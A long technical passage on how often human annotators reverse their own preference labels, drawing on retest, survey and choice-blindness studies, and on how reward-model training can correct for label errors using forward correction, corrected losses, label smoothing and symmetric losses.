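
Collecting a few repeats from each of many annotators is therefore safer than collecting many repeats from a few. But the table may understate the standard errors, because an annotator's preferences can change together. If each annotator changed either all eight preferences between sessions or none, the standard error for 50 annotators would be 0.066, even if they all had the same error rate. For the plan with four labels per comparison, it would be about 0.06, compared with 0.026 if all the changes were independent.

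A bootstrap can account for this dependence without a formula. Researchers draw a new sample of annotators with replacement, keep all the labels from each person together, recalculate d, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error. Clayton and colleagues likewise resample whole respondents instead of single answers. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* resampled texts, which suits a study where many people label the same few texts. If a feedback study also gives the same comparisons to many annotators, it should resample both annotators and comparisons.

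### Repeats or new comparisons?

A repeated label costs about as much as a new one and usually adds less to the training data. Suppose the true share preferring A is 0.83 and the error rate is 0.20, so 70 percent of labels favor A. With 100 labels from 100 annotators, the observed share has a standard error of 0.046. With two labels from each of 50 annotators, the standard error is 0.051, because the second label reduces the effect of errors but adds no information about anyone else's preferences. A developer who already knew the error rate would do better to collect labels from new people.

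Repeats are useful mainly because they reveal the error rate, and a modest number is enough. Qiu and colleagues paid $25 for about an hour's work on some 83 pairs of responses, or about $0.30 per pair. At that price, the 1,200 extra labels in the 50-annotator plan would cost about $360. First-session repeats from annotators who don't return would add about $100. Labels for long or technical responses would cost more, whether they were repeats or new.

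For a dataset of 50,000 comparisons, the audit adds 2.4 percent to the number of labels. Labeling every comparison four times would add 150,000 labels and cost $45,000. If labels were independent, this would reduce the standard error of d from 0.026 to 0.002, but the extra precision would be of little use because memory, unequal error rates and changes of preference within a session could all distort the estimate by more than 0.002. More labels collected in the same way would not remove that distortion. The developer would learn more by spending part of the money on audits of different groups of annotators and kinds of prompt.

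An audit of this size can't grade individual annotators. Each annotator supplies 16 within-session pairs of labels, so an estimated reversal rate of 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.10. Expert checks also need large samples. On three of the four datasets that *How Humans Help LLMs* examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator to distinguish careful annotators from careless ones fairly reliably. Repeats avoid the cost of an expert and don't penalize unusual tastes. But in the paper's model, self-agreement depends on both how often annotators pay attention and how stable their labels are when they do, so low self-agreement doesn't show which of the two is the problem.

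Repeating every comparison is easier to justify for a small test set used to evaluate reward models. Three extra labels on each of 1,000 comparisons would cost about $900 at the same rate. The developer could then report a model's accuracy separately for comparisons that annotators labeled consistently and those on which they reversed themselves.

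## How often do people reverse themselves, and why?

Feedback datasets contain few repeated labels, so the estimates come from very small studies. In one study, ten people repeated comparisons after three days and did not choose the same side in about a third of them. Other studies repeated ratings instead of choices, or searched existing datasets for items that one annotator had scored more than once. Survey researchers have far more evidence on repeated choices, but they disagree about why people's answers change.

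### A retest after three days

The retest is part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of assistants that store facts about their users. Participants compared two responses to each question, which came from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both, but for one it also received nine stored facts about the participant. One person had asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The response that used the stored facts suggested starting around noon, when this person was usually most productive. The person strongly preferred the response written without those facts.

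Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their comparisons again. They favored the same response in 51 (68 percent). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had first called a response "much better" (73.9 percent), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it only "slightly better" (58.6 percent).

The sample is too small to show that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones, though it makes sense that they would be. If both were equally stable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The treatment of ties may also widen the gap, because a move to "about the same" counts as a failure to choose the same side, and that option is one step from a slight preference but two from a strong one.

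The comparisons were also unusual because a language model screened 100 pairs of responses for each participant and kept 15 in which the stored facts had made a substantial difference. Participants' circumstances may have changed between sessions as well. Someone who has since given a presentation may judge advice about preparing for it differently.

A reversal rate of 32 percent is probably too high for some datasets. Pairs of InstructGPT contractors who labeled the same comparison disagreed 27.4 percent of the time. Differences in taste between people add to that figure but not to the rate at which one person reverses, so retesting those contractors on the same comparisons should have produced a reversal rate of about 27 percent or less, unless their later preferences tended to be the opposite of their earlier ones.

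### What the 32 percent leaves open

If we assume for now that participants switched to the other response in all 24 of the remaining comparisons, the between-session reversal rate B is 0.32. Separating error from changing preferences requires the within-session reversal rate W, which the study did not measure. Without it, the reversals could all be due to an error rate of 0.20 with no change in preferences, or to a switch rate d of 0.32 with no errors.

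Borrowing W from surveys gives an answer in between. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, repeated two-way questions within 53 surveys, usually about political candidates or policies. On average, 23.0 percent of people changed their answer. With W = 0.23, the error rate is 0.13, and the formula for the switch rate gives

d = (0.32 − 0.23) / (1 − 2 × 0.23) = 0.17.

The result depends heavily on which survey supplies W:

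| Within-session rate W | Source of W | Error rate e | Switch rate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumption that nobody errs | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.12 | Volunteers in a housing survey | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 0.23 | Average of 53 surveys | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.32 | Assumption that no preference changes | 0.20 | 0 |

The volunteers come from one of the two-session surveys by Clayton and colleagues. In the other survey, participants recruited on Prolific reversed 39 percent of their choices within a sitting. Participants in the retest, who also came from Prolific, reversed 32 percent. Because the within-sitting rate is higher, the formula would give a negative switch rate.

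Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Even if 0.23 were the right value of W for these participants, the 95 percent confidence interval for d would run from about zero to 0.36. This interval assumes the 75 comparisons are independent, but they came from only ten people, so the real interval is probably wider.

Some of the 24 changed answers may also have been ties rather than reversals. In the study's main data, participants chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments, or 18 percent. If they had done so equally often in the retest, 13 or 14 of the changed answers would have been ties. That would leave only 10 or 11 reversals, or about 17 percent of the comparisons in which participants chose a side both times. This is below the borrowed within-session rate of 23 percent, so there would be no sign of changed preferences. People who preferred one response the first time probably declare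 fewer ties than average, so this example may overstate the number of ties. A count of the ties in the retest would show how many of the changed answers were reversals.

A model's accuracy at predicting labels can also exceed the annotators' self-agreement rate. The study's model for predicting strong preferences was right 72.8 percent of the time, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes as close to the self-agreement rate of 73.9 percent. But if every reversal of a strong preference came from error, the error rate would be 15 percent, and a model that always predicted the true preference would match 85 percent of the labels. Self-agreement is lower because either of the two labels can be wrong.

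### Repeated scores

Qiu and colleagues repeated items within a session, but they asked about similarity instead of preference. Each of their eight annotators saw three pairs of responses a second time, with the sides switched, and rated on a five-point scale how similar the two responses were overall, in form and in meaning. Of the 24 repeat ratings for each question, 16 matched the first rating for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. None differed from the first by more than one point. Ratings from two different annotators were within one point of each other only about 80 percent of the time.

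These annotators were quite consistent, but we can't get the missing value of W from their similarity ratings. Similarity probably depends less on taste than preference does, and a move from 3 to 4 on a similarity scale has no equivalent in a choice between two responses. Switching the sides also can't reveal a habit of favoring the left response, because two responses are equally similar in either order.

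Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, where people rated model responses, and in PluriHarms, where they rated how harmful a request was. Both datasets use a 100-point scale. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20 percent of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

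Both figures include differences that an annotator may have intended. Only three of the seven pairs of requests in the PluriHarms ratings had the same meaning. In each of the other four, the researchers expected one request to get a higher harm rating. When the two requests meant the same thing, 29 percent of 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17 percent differed by more than 30. In the most extreme case, an annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

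In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator had scored two different responses, so different scores may have been right. The researchers studied in detail the 44 pairs with identical responses from the same model. These pairs can't provide a reversal rate because the search selected only inconsistent scores, leaving out identical items that annotators had scored consistently.

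A large change in score also does not always reverse a choice. An annotator who scores a response 87 and later 54 would still prefer it both times to a response that scores 30. If the other response's score stays the same, the choice reverses only when that score is between 54 and 87. Unstable scoring is therefore much more likely to reverse a choice between two responses of similar quality than between two of very different quality.

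### Did the annotators have a preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 cases by considering the kind of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of the scores, whether different standards would favor different scores, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference. They concluded that 25 (57 percent) were non-attitudes and 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration stands out. Four showed confusion or careless reading, and one was a real preference that the annotator had not fully settled.

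The 57 percent applies only to large inconsistencies in one dataset. It is not an estimate of how often annotators have no preference behind their labels, or even behind the labels they would reverse. The 44 cases also contain far more small talk than many feedback datasets would. Eighteen were greetings, thanks or similar exchanges, and the researchers classified all 18 as non-attitudes.

They take the close match between content and classification as evidence that their categories are meaningful. Seven of the eight factual exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, while none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks were. But the kind of content was one of the factors they used to classify each case, so some of this match results from the method itself.

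The method can also misclassify a slip as a non-attitude. One annotator gave a score of 89, and later 15, to an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache. The researchers saw no basis for a preference that could explain the difference. But the explanation's accuracy is a good reason to score it highly, so the 15 could be a mistake. In their scheme, careless scoring typically means giving a moderate or high score to a response that clearly failed, so a careless low score for a good response is likely to be classed as a non-attitude.

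Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. Two or three scores per item are too few to settle these cases. If an annotator rated the geocaching answer ten more times and gave it about 89 on nine of them, the 15 would look like a slip. Scores scattered across the whole scale would make a non-attitude more likely.

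Inattention could also explain these reversals. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among annotators who pass attention checks, which are questions with an obvious or prescribed answer. Jenke and King give reasons to doubt that such checks identify careful people. Pass rates on six common checks ranged from about 30 percent to nearly 100 percent. When they gave some of the checks at both the start and the end of a survey, people's results were no more stable than their answers to ordinary questions. An annotator who passes a check may therefore be inattentive a few minutes later.

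In the PluriHarms data, annotators with below-median inconsistency also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than those with above-median inconsistency. Purely random errors would not obviously produce this pattern. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency skews ratings in one direction and doesn't just scatter them around the right value.

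The limits of the scale could explain part of this pattern. If an annotator scores every request between 90 and 100, their repeated scores for the same request can never differ by 15 points, while someone whose scores center on 50 has room to vary that much. Harsh annotators would then look more consistent even if they paid no more attention than lenient ones. A choice between two responses has no such scale, so the pattern may not appear in comparison data.

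### Randomness in the choice itself

Jenke and King attribute a large part of reversals to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning randomness in how people think and decide, and argue that neither missing preferences nor badly designed questions explain most of them. They ran 59 surveys over three years, and the average reversal rate of 23.0 percent comes from the 53 that measured reversals with a standard design. A 1948 survey that asked people twice about their vote, a month apart, gives a rate between 11 and 33 percent. Better survey methods do not seem to have made people's answers much more stable since then.

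Their case against non-attitudes rests on decades of research showing that people have real political preferences and that persuasion rarely changes them. This is good evidence that most people have preferences, but a minority without any could still produce most of the reversals. If 46 percent of respondents picked at random and everyone else always repeated their answer, the reversal rate would be 23 percent. Non-attitudes may also be more common in feedback data, because an annotator may have only a minute to form an opinion about two unfamiliar answers, while people have years to form opinions about political parties.

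Jenke and King tested whether poor wording caused the reversals by randomly giving people either the original or an improved version of four questions from a national election survey. With the improved wording, reversals were slightly more common for two questions and slightly less common for the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This counts against bad wording as the main cause, at least for those questions.

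They also tested the idea that people answer according to whichever consideration is on their mind. If that were the main cause of reversals, drawing attention to the same consideration before both presentations should make answers more stable. Answers did not become measurably more stable for any of the four considerations tested, which were a candidate's age, race, gender and personal qualities. This is some evidence against the view that constructed preferences cause many reversals. But Jenke and King's *Supplementary Appendix* (2026) gives a sample of only 1,037 people across these four considerations and the control group, so the test could have missed an effect of several percentage points.

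None of these experiments rules out slips by the respondents. Jenke and King use "measurement error" for flaws in the survey, and they list memory failures and fluctuations in brain activity among the sources of intrinsic randomness. Birnbaum counts forgetting and misreading as errors. Misreading a clear question because of a wandering mind would therefore be intrinsic randomness to Jenke and King but error to Birnbaum.

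The disagreement is thus partly about words. King also worked on the correction by Clayton and colleagues, which treats reversals as errors. Jenke and King accept that correction for some purposes, provided that researchers interpret the reversed answers as accidental swaps. Researchers using feedback data need to know whether the two labels reflect different preferences, and calling the cause "intrinsic" does not settle that.

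### Choosing the less likely option on purpose

The most direct evidence for random choice comes from eight experiments in which Jenke and King told people how likely each option was to be better. In the first, respondents learned that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country. They knew nothing else about the candidates, and voted in races for four offices. Choosing A every time gave the best chance of being right, but 45 percent mixed their votes. Across the eight experiments, about half of the respondents chose inconsistently.

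Many of these people may have been probability matching, which means choosing each option as often as they think it is right. An annotator who is 75 percent sure that response A is better, and picks it 75 percent of the time, would reverse 37.5 percent of repeated labels without misreading anything or clicking the wrong button. These labels would be right only 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if the annotator always picked A.

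Such reversals don't fit well as either error or changing preference. The annotator's belief about the responses stays the same, so treating the two labels as different preferences would be misleading. The true-and-error model would count these labels as errors, but the annotator picked B deliberately, so asking for more care might not help.

It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary labeling. The respondents voted in several races, and some may have split their votes to hedge against being wrong about a candidate. An annotator who sees one comparison again after twenty others has no such reason to choose differently. The experiments also gave people an explicit probability, which may have encouraged them to match their choices to it. The experiments show that people sometimes choose inconsistently when their beliefs are fixed, but not what share of the 23 percent arises this way.

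Jenke and King also found that reversals were more common when the candidates shared more attributes, as the Bradley–Terry model would predict if similar candidates were close in value. But even when the candidates differed in all six attributes, including party, education and race, about 20 percent of respondents changed their answer. They argue that a model in which each option's value varies randomly would predict far fewer reversals for such different candidates.

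That argument assumes that a large difference makes the choice easy. A voter might dislike the personal qualities of their own party's candidate and like those of the opponent. The candidates would differ in both party and personal qualities and still be hard to choose between. Similarly, an annotator could find a short, blunt response and a long, friendly one equally attractive.

Both two-session surveys by Clayton and colleagues found more reversals between sessions than within them. Fixed probabilities of choosing each option can't explain this difference either. Momentary randomness may account for many of the reversals within a session, while changes over days or weeks add others.

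### Hurry, difficulty and distraction

Some reversals clearly come from rushing. Jenke and King randomly limited how long people could spend on each question. With two seconds, people reversed about half of their answers, as they would by tossing a coin. With six seconds, they reversed 26 percent. Among people who chose their own pace, reversals became less common as time spent on a question rose to about ten seconds, then leveled off at 22 percent.

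The overall average was 23 percent, so dropping rushed answers would have fixed only a small part of the problem in these surveys. Model responses can take much longer to read than a table of candidates' attributes, so the ten-second figure doesn't show how long annotators need. A labeling platform could find the corresponding point for its own comparisons by plotting the reversal rate against annotation time.

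People also reverse themselves more often on harder questions. Across 11 survey questions, the ones that took longer to answer generally had more changed answers. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53 percent changed their position on a seven-point scale about environmental regulation. Part of this difference comes from the format, because a seven-point scale offers many more ways to change an answer than a two-way choice. The pattern still suggests that people comparing long or technical responses may reverse themselves more often than people in the conjoint surveys did.

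People with other things on their minds also reversed more often. About 34 percent of respondents who said they were very preoccupied before the survey changed their answer, compared with 21 percent of those who said they were not at all preoccupied. The very preoccupied respondents also spent nearly five seconds less on the question. This is only a correlation. Jenke and King tried several ways of making people's minds wander more or less during a survey, and none had a reliable effect.

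Eye tracking hints at what happens when people reverse themselves. Using webcams, Jenke and King recorded where 609 people looked each time they saw the same question. People whose gaze paths differed more between the two viewings were more likely to change their answer. To check how much of the difference came from the equipment, the researchers also pointed the webcam at a video of one person's face and played it twice. The recorded paths still differed, but by much less than for real respondents.

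This finding is consistent with both annotator error and changing preferences. An annotator who looks at a different paragraph the second time may be correcting an oversight or may have come to value something else more.

Two groups of researchers disagree about which people are inconsistent. Jenke and King found that the reversal rate was 11 percentage points lower in the oldest age group than in the youngest. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation between annotators. Both could be right, because the first result comes from repeated choices and the second from different ratings of similar requests. Comparison data is more like the repeated choices.

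### Shared working conditions

Preferences may also depend on annotators' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or exposure to distressing material could change which responses annotators reward. Annotators who work under the same conditions might then change their preferences in the same direction. The paper proposes tests of this idea but reports no measured reversal rates.

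If fatigue changes what annotators prefer, collecting more labels would not remove the effect. Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer A when rested and 40 percent prefer it when exhausted. If half of the labels come from each state, A will get about 60 percent of the labels, however many the developer collects. This can happen without any annotator making a mistake, but the result would not describe what annotators prefer when rested.

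Repeated labels could test the idea if researchers recorded when annotators worked and what they had worked on beforehand. If it is right, an annotator's labels should agree more often within a shift than between a rested shift and an exhausting one, and several annotators should change their labels in similar ways after similar work. Independent errors and individual changes in preference would not produce that shared pattern, although new instructions to the whole group could.

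### When people do not notice a swapped choice

Another experiment tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on Prolific to choose the better response in 20 comparisons each. In four of the 20, Wu used the next page to show participants the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness" and had previously found it in choices between photographs of faces.

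Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent. In 42 cases, they gave reasons that matched the response they had rejected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

The experiment provides no reversal rate because nobody faced the same choice twice, so it does not show that 91 percent of preferences were unstable. Wu names the stability of repeated choices as a subject for future research. Someone who fails to notice the swap might still pick the original response if shown both again, just as people often forget what they chose from a menu and choose it again on the next visit for the same reasons.

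The written justifications support this more cautious reading. In 69 cases (34.5 percent), participants gave reasons that matched the response they had originally chosen, even though the page displayed the other one. They may have remembered what they liked and started writing without reading the page closely. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match to either response. Only 21 percent showed clear signs that the participant had adopted the swapped choice. Wu sorted the justifications mainly with language models and then checked the results, so the exact shares are uncertain.

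Some swaps may have been hard to spot because the two responses only had to differ by a little more than a tenth of their characters, and the page hid the original, so participants could not compare them. Some participants may have noticed a swap but decided not to object. Nine who raised no objection during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterward.

The result is better evidence about memory, because an annotator who does not notice a swap seconds after choosing may not remember the label well enough to copy it later in the session. Two of the survey experiments support this. Jenke and King found that people who said they remembered a question were no better at recalling their answer than people who did not. Placing up to three questions between the two presentations also made no clear difference to the reversal rate, although only 208 people took part in that test. The 69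 justifications that matched the original response show that people do remember some of the content, at least for a few seconds.

The experiment also raises a problem for using explanations to identify mistakes. An annotator who clicks A by accident and is later asked why they chose A may invent a reason instead of reporting the slip. The swaps imitated this situation by attributing to participants a choice they had not made. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators review explanations without knowing who had written them, which should have reduced the pressure to defend their own labels.

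Asking annotators about a wrong label could change their preference. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a swapped photograph as their own choice were more likely to choose that face later. If the same happens with model responses, an annotator who defends an accidental label may come to prefer the response it favors, and the mistake would look like a stable preference on a later retest.

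## What should a reward model do if the reversals are errors?

Suppose for now that every reversal is a slip, and that annotators slip equally often on every comparison. A reward model should then reproduce what annotators truly prefer, without the mistakes in their labels. Standard training fits the labels, mistakes included. A developer can use repeated labels to estimate the error rate e, then use e to correct for the slips. The same correction does harm if annotators slip mostly when two responses are close in quality.

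### How random errors shrink score differences

Let Δ be the true score difference r_A − r_B, and let σ(Δ) be the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator truly prefers A. With random errors, the share of labels for A is

P = e + (1−2e)σ(Δ).

This is the earlier formula for P, with σ(Δ) in place of the true share p. Standard training fits the difference whose logistic function equals P, and that difference is too small.

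When 70 percent of labels favor A, the labels taken at face value imply a difference of 0.85. If e is 0.20, the true share is about 0.83 and the difference should be log(0.83/0.17), or about 1.6. If e is 0.30, everyone prefers A and no finite difference is large enough.

The shrinkage is worse for large differences:

| True difference | Fitted difference, e = 0.10 | Fitted difference, e = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
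| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 1.39 |

Small differences shrink to roughly 1−2e times their true size. However large the true difference is, the fitted difference can't exceed log((1−e)/e), the value in the last row, because B still gets at least a share e of the labels when A is much better.

The shrunken differences also don't add up. If A's true score is 2 above B's and B's is 2 above C's, then A's is 4 above C's. With e = 0.20, the labels for the first two comparisons imply differences that total about 2, but the labels for A against C imply a difference of 1.32. No three scores fit all three comparisons exactly, so standard training finds scores that fit them only approximately.

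### When the shrinkage matters

Random errors don't change which response gets more labels. As long as e is below one half, P is above one half exactly when σ(Δ) is, so with enough labels the reward model still ranks the responses correctly.

Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks responses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change which response that is. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) therefore argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the scores rank every response correctly, RLHF improves on the starting model as judged by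 the true scores. This guarantee is weak because it doesn't establish how large the improvement is.

Larger reward differences make RLHF move the language model further. The usual objective is the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for departing from the starting model. At the optimum, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and β is 0.5. The true difference of 1.61 would raise the probability of A to 96 percent, but the fitted difference of 0.85 raises it only to 84 percent.

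Lowering β would fix this pair but not all pairs at once. With e = 0.20, multiplying every fitted difference by 1.76 restores a true difference of 1, but turns a true difference of 4 into 2.3. Rescaling all the scores has the same limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from people's choices between video clips, and gave the scores a constant standard deviation before using them. That undoes only uniform shrinkage, so it also can't help if annotators make more mistakes on some topics than on others. Differences on the error-prone topics would shrink more, and training would put less weight on them.

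Learning the right order takes more labels when some of them are wrong. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a simplified class of models, they show that their version of DPO, corrected for label errors, needs roughly 1/(1−2e)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean ones. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of e = 0.10 and 2.8 times at e = 0.20.

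### Building the errors into the predictions

The most direct remedy is to have the reward model predict the labels, mistakes included. The probability of a label for A becomes

(1−e)σ(Δ) + eσ(−Δ),

and training minimizes the usual loss with this probability in it. The scores now describe true preferences, and the formula adds the errors afterward. For the 70 percent comparison with e = 0.20, the loss is lowest at a difference of 1.61.

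Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) call this forward correction in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. They prove that with the right error rate and a flexible enough model, the best fit to the noisy labels is the same as the best fit to clean ones.

Christiano and colleagues used a version of it in 2017. They assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, which gives a 5 percent error rate because half of the random answers are right by luck. They did this because people make some mistakes however different the two clips are, whereas under the Bradley–Terry rule the error rate approaches zero as the difference grows.

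Forward correction makes training less sensitive to labels that strongly contradict the current scores. Suppose the model scores B 4 points above A and the next label is for A. If the scores are right and the error rate e is 0.20, the label has a 93 percent chance of being a mistake. Standard training pushes the two scores together with a strength of 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. Forward correction reduces this to 0.05. But a model with confidently wrong scores also learns slowly from correct labels.

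### Correcting the loss instead

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, leave the predictions alone and change the loss. Let ℓ_A be the ordinary loss for a label of A and ℓ_B the ordinary loss for a label of B. When the annotator's label is A, the corrected loss is

[(1−e)ℓ_A − eℓ_B] / (1−2e).

With e = 0.20 this is 1.33ℓ_A − 0.33ℓ_B. For a label of B, the two losses trade places. An annotator who truly prefers A gives the label A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent of the time, and the average corrected loss is

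0.80(1.33ℓ_A − 0.33ℓ_B) + 0.20(1.33ℓ_B − 0.33ℓ_A) = ℓ_A.

The ℓ_B terms cancel, leaving the loss that a correct label would have produced. On the 70 percent comparison, the average is 0.83ℓ_A + 0.17ℓ_B, as if 83 percent of the labels had favored A and none were mistakes. The best difference is again 1.61.

With many labels per comparison, the two corrections agree. With only one, the corrected loss has a weakness. The ordinary losses differ by exactly Δ, so the corrected loss for a label of A equals

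ℓ_A − Δe/(1−2e),

which falls forever as Δ grows. A flexible model can keep lowering it by raising the score of every chosen response, including those that annotators chose by mistake. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of training steps. The correction adds e/(1−2e) to the strength of every push, or 0.33 when e is 0.20. Pushes from mistaken labels also get stronger, and the method works on average because correct labels outnumber them.

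Patrini and colleagues found forward correction more robust in their experiments on classifying images and text, but *Label Noise* (2023) points out that it can still overfit. With e = 0.20, a model that predicted every true preference with certainty would have an average loss of 0.50, because one label in five would contradict it. A model that memorized every label, including the errors, could reach 0.22. *Label Noise* therefore proposes limiting how low the loss can go during training, since a loss below the level expected from the error rate is a sign of memorization.

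### Label smoothing and symmetric losses

Label smoothing uses a similar loss but shrinks score differences instead of enlarging them. It replaces a label for A with a mixture, here 80 percent A and 20 percent B, which adds simulated errors to the real ones. The loss becomes 0.80ℓ_A + 0.20ℓ_B, with a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus. On the 70 percent comparison, the mixtures average 62 percent A, and the fitted difference falls from 0.85 to 0.49.

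It can still help when each comparison has one label, because it stops the model from becoming too sure of any of them. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this with a language model that completed movie reviews. They used a sentiment classifier to decide which completion was truly more positive, then reversed each of 10,000 training labels with a probability of 40 percent:

| Method | Plain training | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | Plain training on clean labels |
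|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Separate reward model | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The figures are average sentiment scores after training. Smoothing made DPO worse but helped when there was a separate reward model. The corrected loss did best in both cases, though the noise was exactly the kind it assumes.

A developer who needs only the order of responses can avoid estimating e altogether. Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, for which ℓ_A and ℓ_B always add up to the same constant K. If the true preference is A, the expected loss with errors is

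(1−e)ℓ_A + eℓ_B = (1−2e)ℓ_A + eK.

With these losses, a constant error rate only rescales the loss and adds a fixed amount, so the model that does best on clean labels also does best on noisy ones. However, the model's scores don't reflect how strong a preference is. With the sigmoid loss, for example, a 70 percent majority and a 95 percent majority both push the score difference up without limit.

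### Replacing a guessed error rate with a measured one

Natarajan and colleagues and Chowdhury and colleagues both assume in their theory that the error rate is known. In practice, they try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 gave the most accurate predictions. This is a sensible way to choose a training setting, but it doesn't measure the error rate well. Accuracy depends on the order of the scores, which random errors don't change, so the best value may reflect how easily the model overfits.

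Other choices of error rate are no better justified. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues don't explain their 10 percent, and instead fits the rate of random answers to the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an error rate between 0.05 and 0.20, which it says covers most real annotation. For the 70 percent comparison, a rate of 0.05 gives a reward difference of 0.96, and a rate of 0.20 gives 1.61.

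Patrini and colleagues estimate error rates from single labels by looking for "perfect examples", items whose true class is certain. If everyone truly prefers A and 10 percent of labels are for B, the error rate must be 0.10. Assuming that such items exist is reasonable for photographs of dogs and trucks, but with preferences, the 10 percent may come from people who really prefer B. Patrini and colleagues found that the noise estimate was the bottleneck even in their own experiments.

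Repeats remove the need for perfect examples, provided that preferences hold still within a session. If annotators reverse 32 percent of repeated comparisons, e is 0.20, and the developer puts that number into the forward correction or the corrected loss. The result depends heavily on getting it right:

| Error rate used | Implied true share | Fitted difference when P = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
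| 0.10 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.30 | 1 | No finite value |

If the real rate is 0.20, using 0.15 makes the difference 0.31 too small, while using 0.25 makes it 0.59 too large. With 400 independent pairs of labels, the 95 percent confidence interval for e runs from about 0.16 to 0.24, which corresponds to differences from 1.35 to 2.04. A value toward the lower end of the interval is safer.

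Overcorrection is worst on lopsided comparisons. If 90 percent of labels favor A and the developer uses e = 0.20, the implied true share is 117 percent, and training drives the two scores apart until something else stops it. Many such comparisons in a dataset are also evidence against the correction's assumption that the error rate is a constant 0.20, because majorities would then rarely be much above 80 percent.

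### When close comparisons cause more errors

Annotators probably make mistakes more often on some comparisons than on others. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of picking the better response rises with the difference in quality, starting at one half when the responses are equally good and approaching one as the difference grows. If this chance is a logistic function of the difference, the labels fit the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, even though every label for the worse response is a mistake. Standard training then recovers the true differences without any correction.

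Suppose everyone prefers A on three comparisons, slightly on the first and strongly on the third. Annotators err 38, 18 and 5 percent of the time. Pooling their repeats gives an estimated error rate of 0.17, and correcting for it as if it were constant does this:

| True difference | Labels for A | Standard fit | Fit corrected with e = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 1.5 | 4.23 |
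| 3 | 95% | 3 | No finite value |

Measuring each comparison's error rate separately doesn't help. Correcting for those rates would show, correctly, that everyone prefers A on all three, and would make all three differences infinite. The correction removes the mistakes, which were the only evidence of how strong each preference was. Whether to correct therefore depends partly on what the scores are for. A developer should remove the errors to estimate the share of people who prefer A, but may need them to estimate how much better A is.

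Repeated labels can show which kind of error is more common. A constant error rate of 0.20 produces a 32 percent reversal rate on every comparison, whether or not it is close. In the example just given, the reversal rates would be 47, 30 and 9 percent. Jenke and King's surveys suggest a mixture, since respondents reversed their choices more often between similar candidates but still did so frequently between very different ones.

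*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes simulated annotators that make both kinds of error. They choose less reliably when the options are close, and they can also reverse a choice with a fixed probability. A reward model can account for both by using the Bradley–Terry rule for errors between close options and forward correction for the fixed-probability reversals. The value of e should then cover only the mistakes that remain when one response is clearly better.

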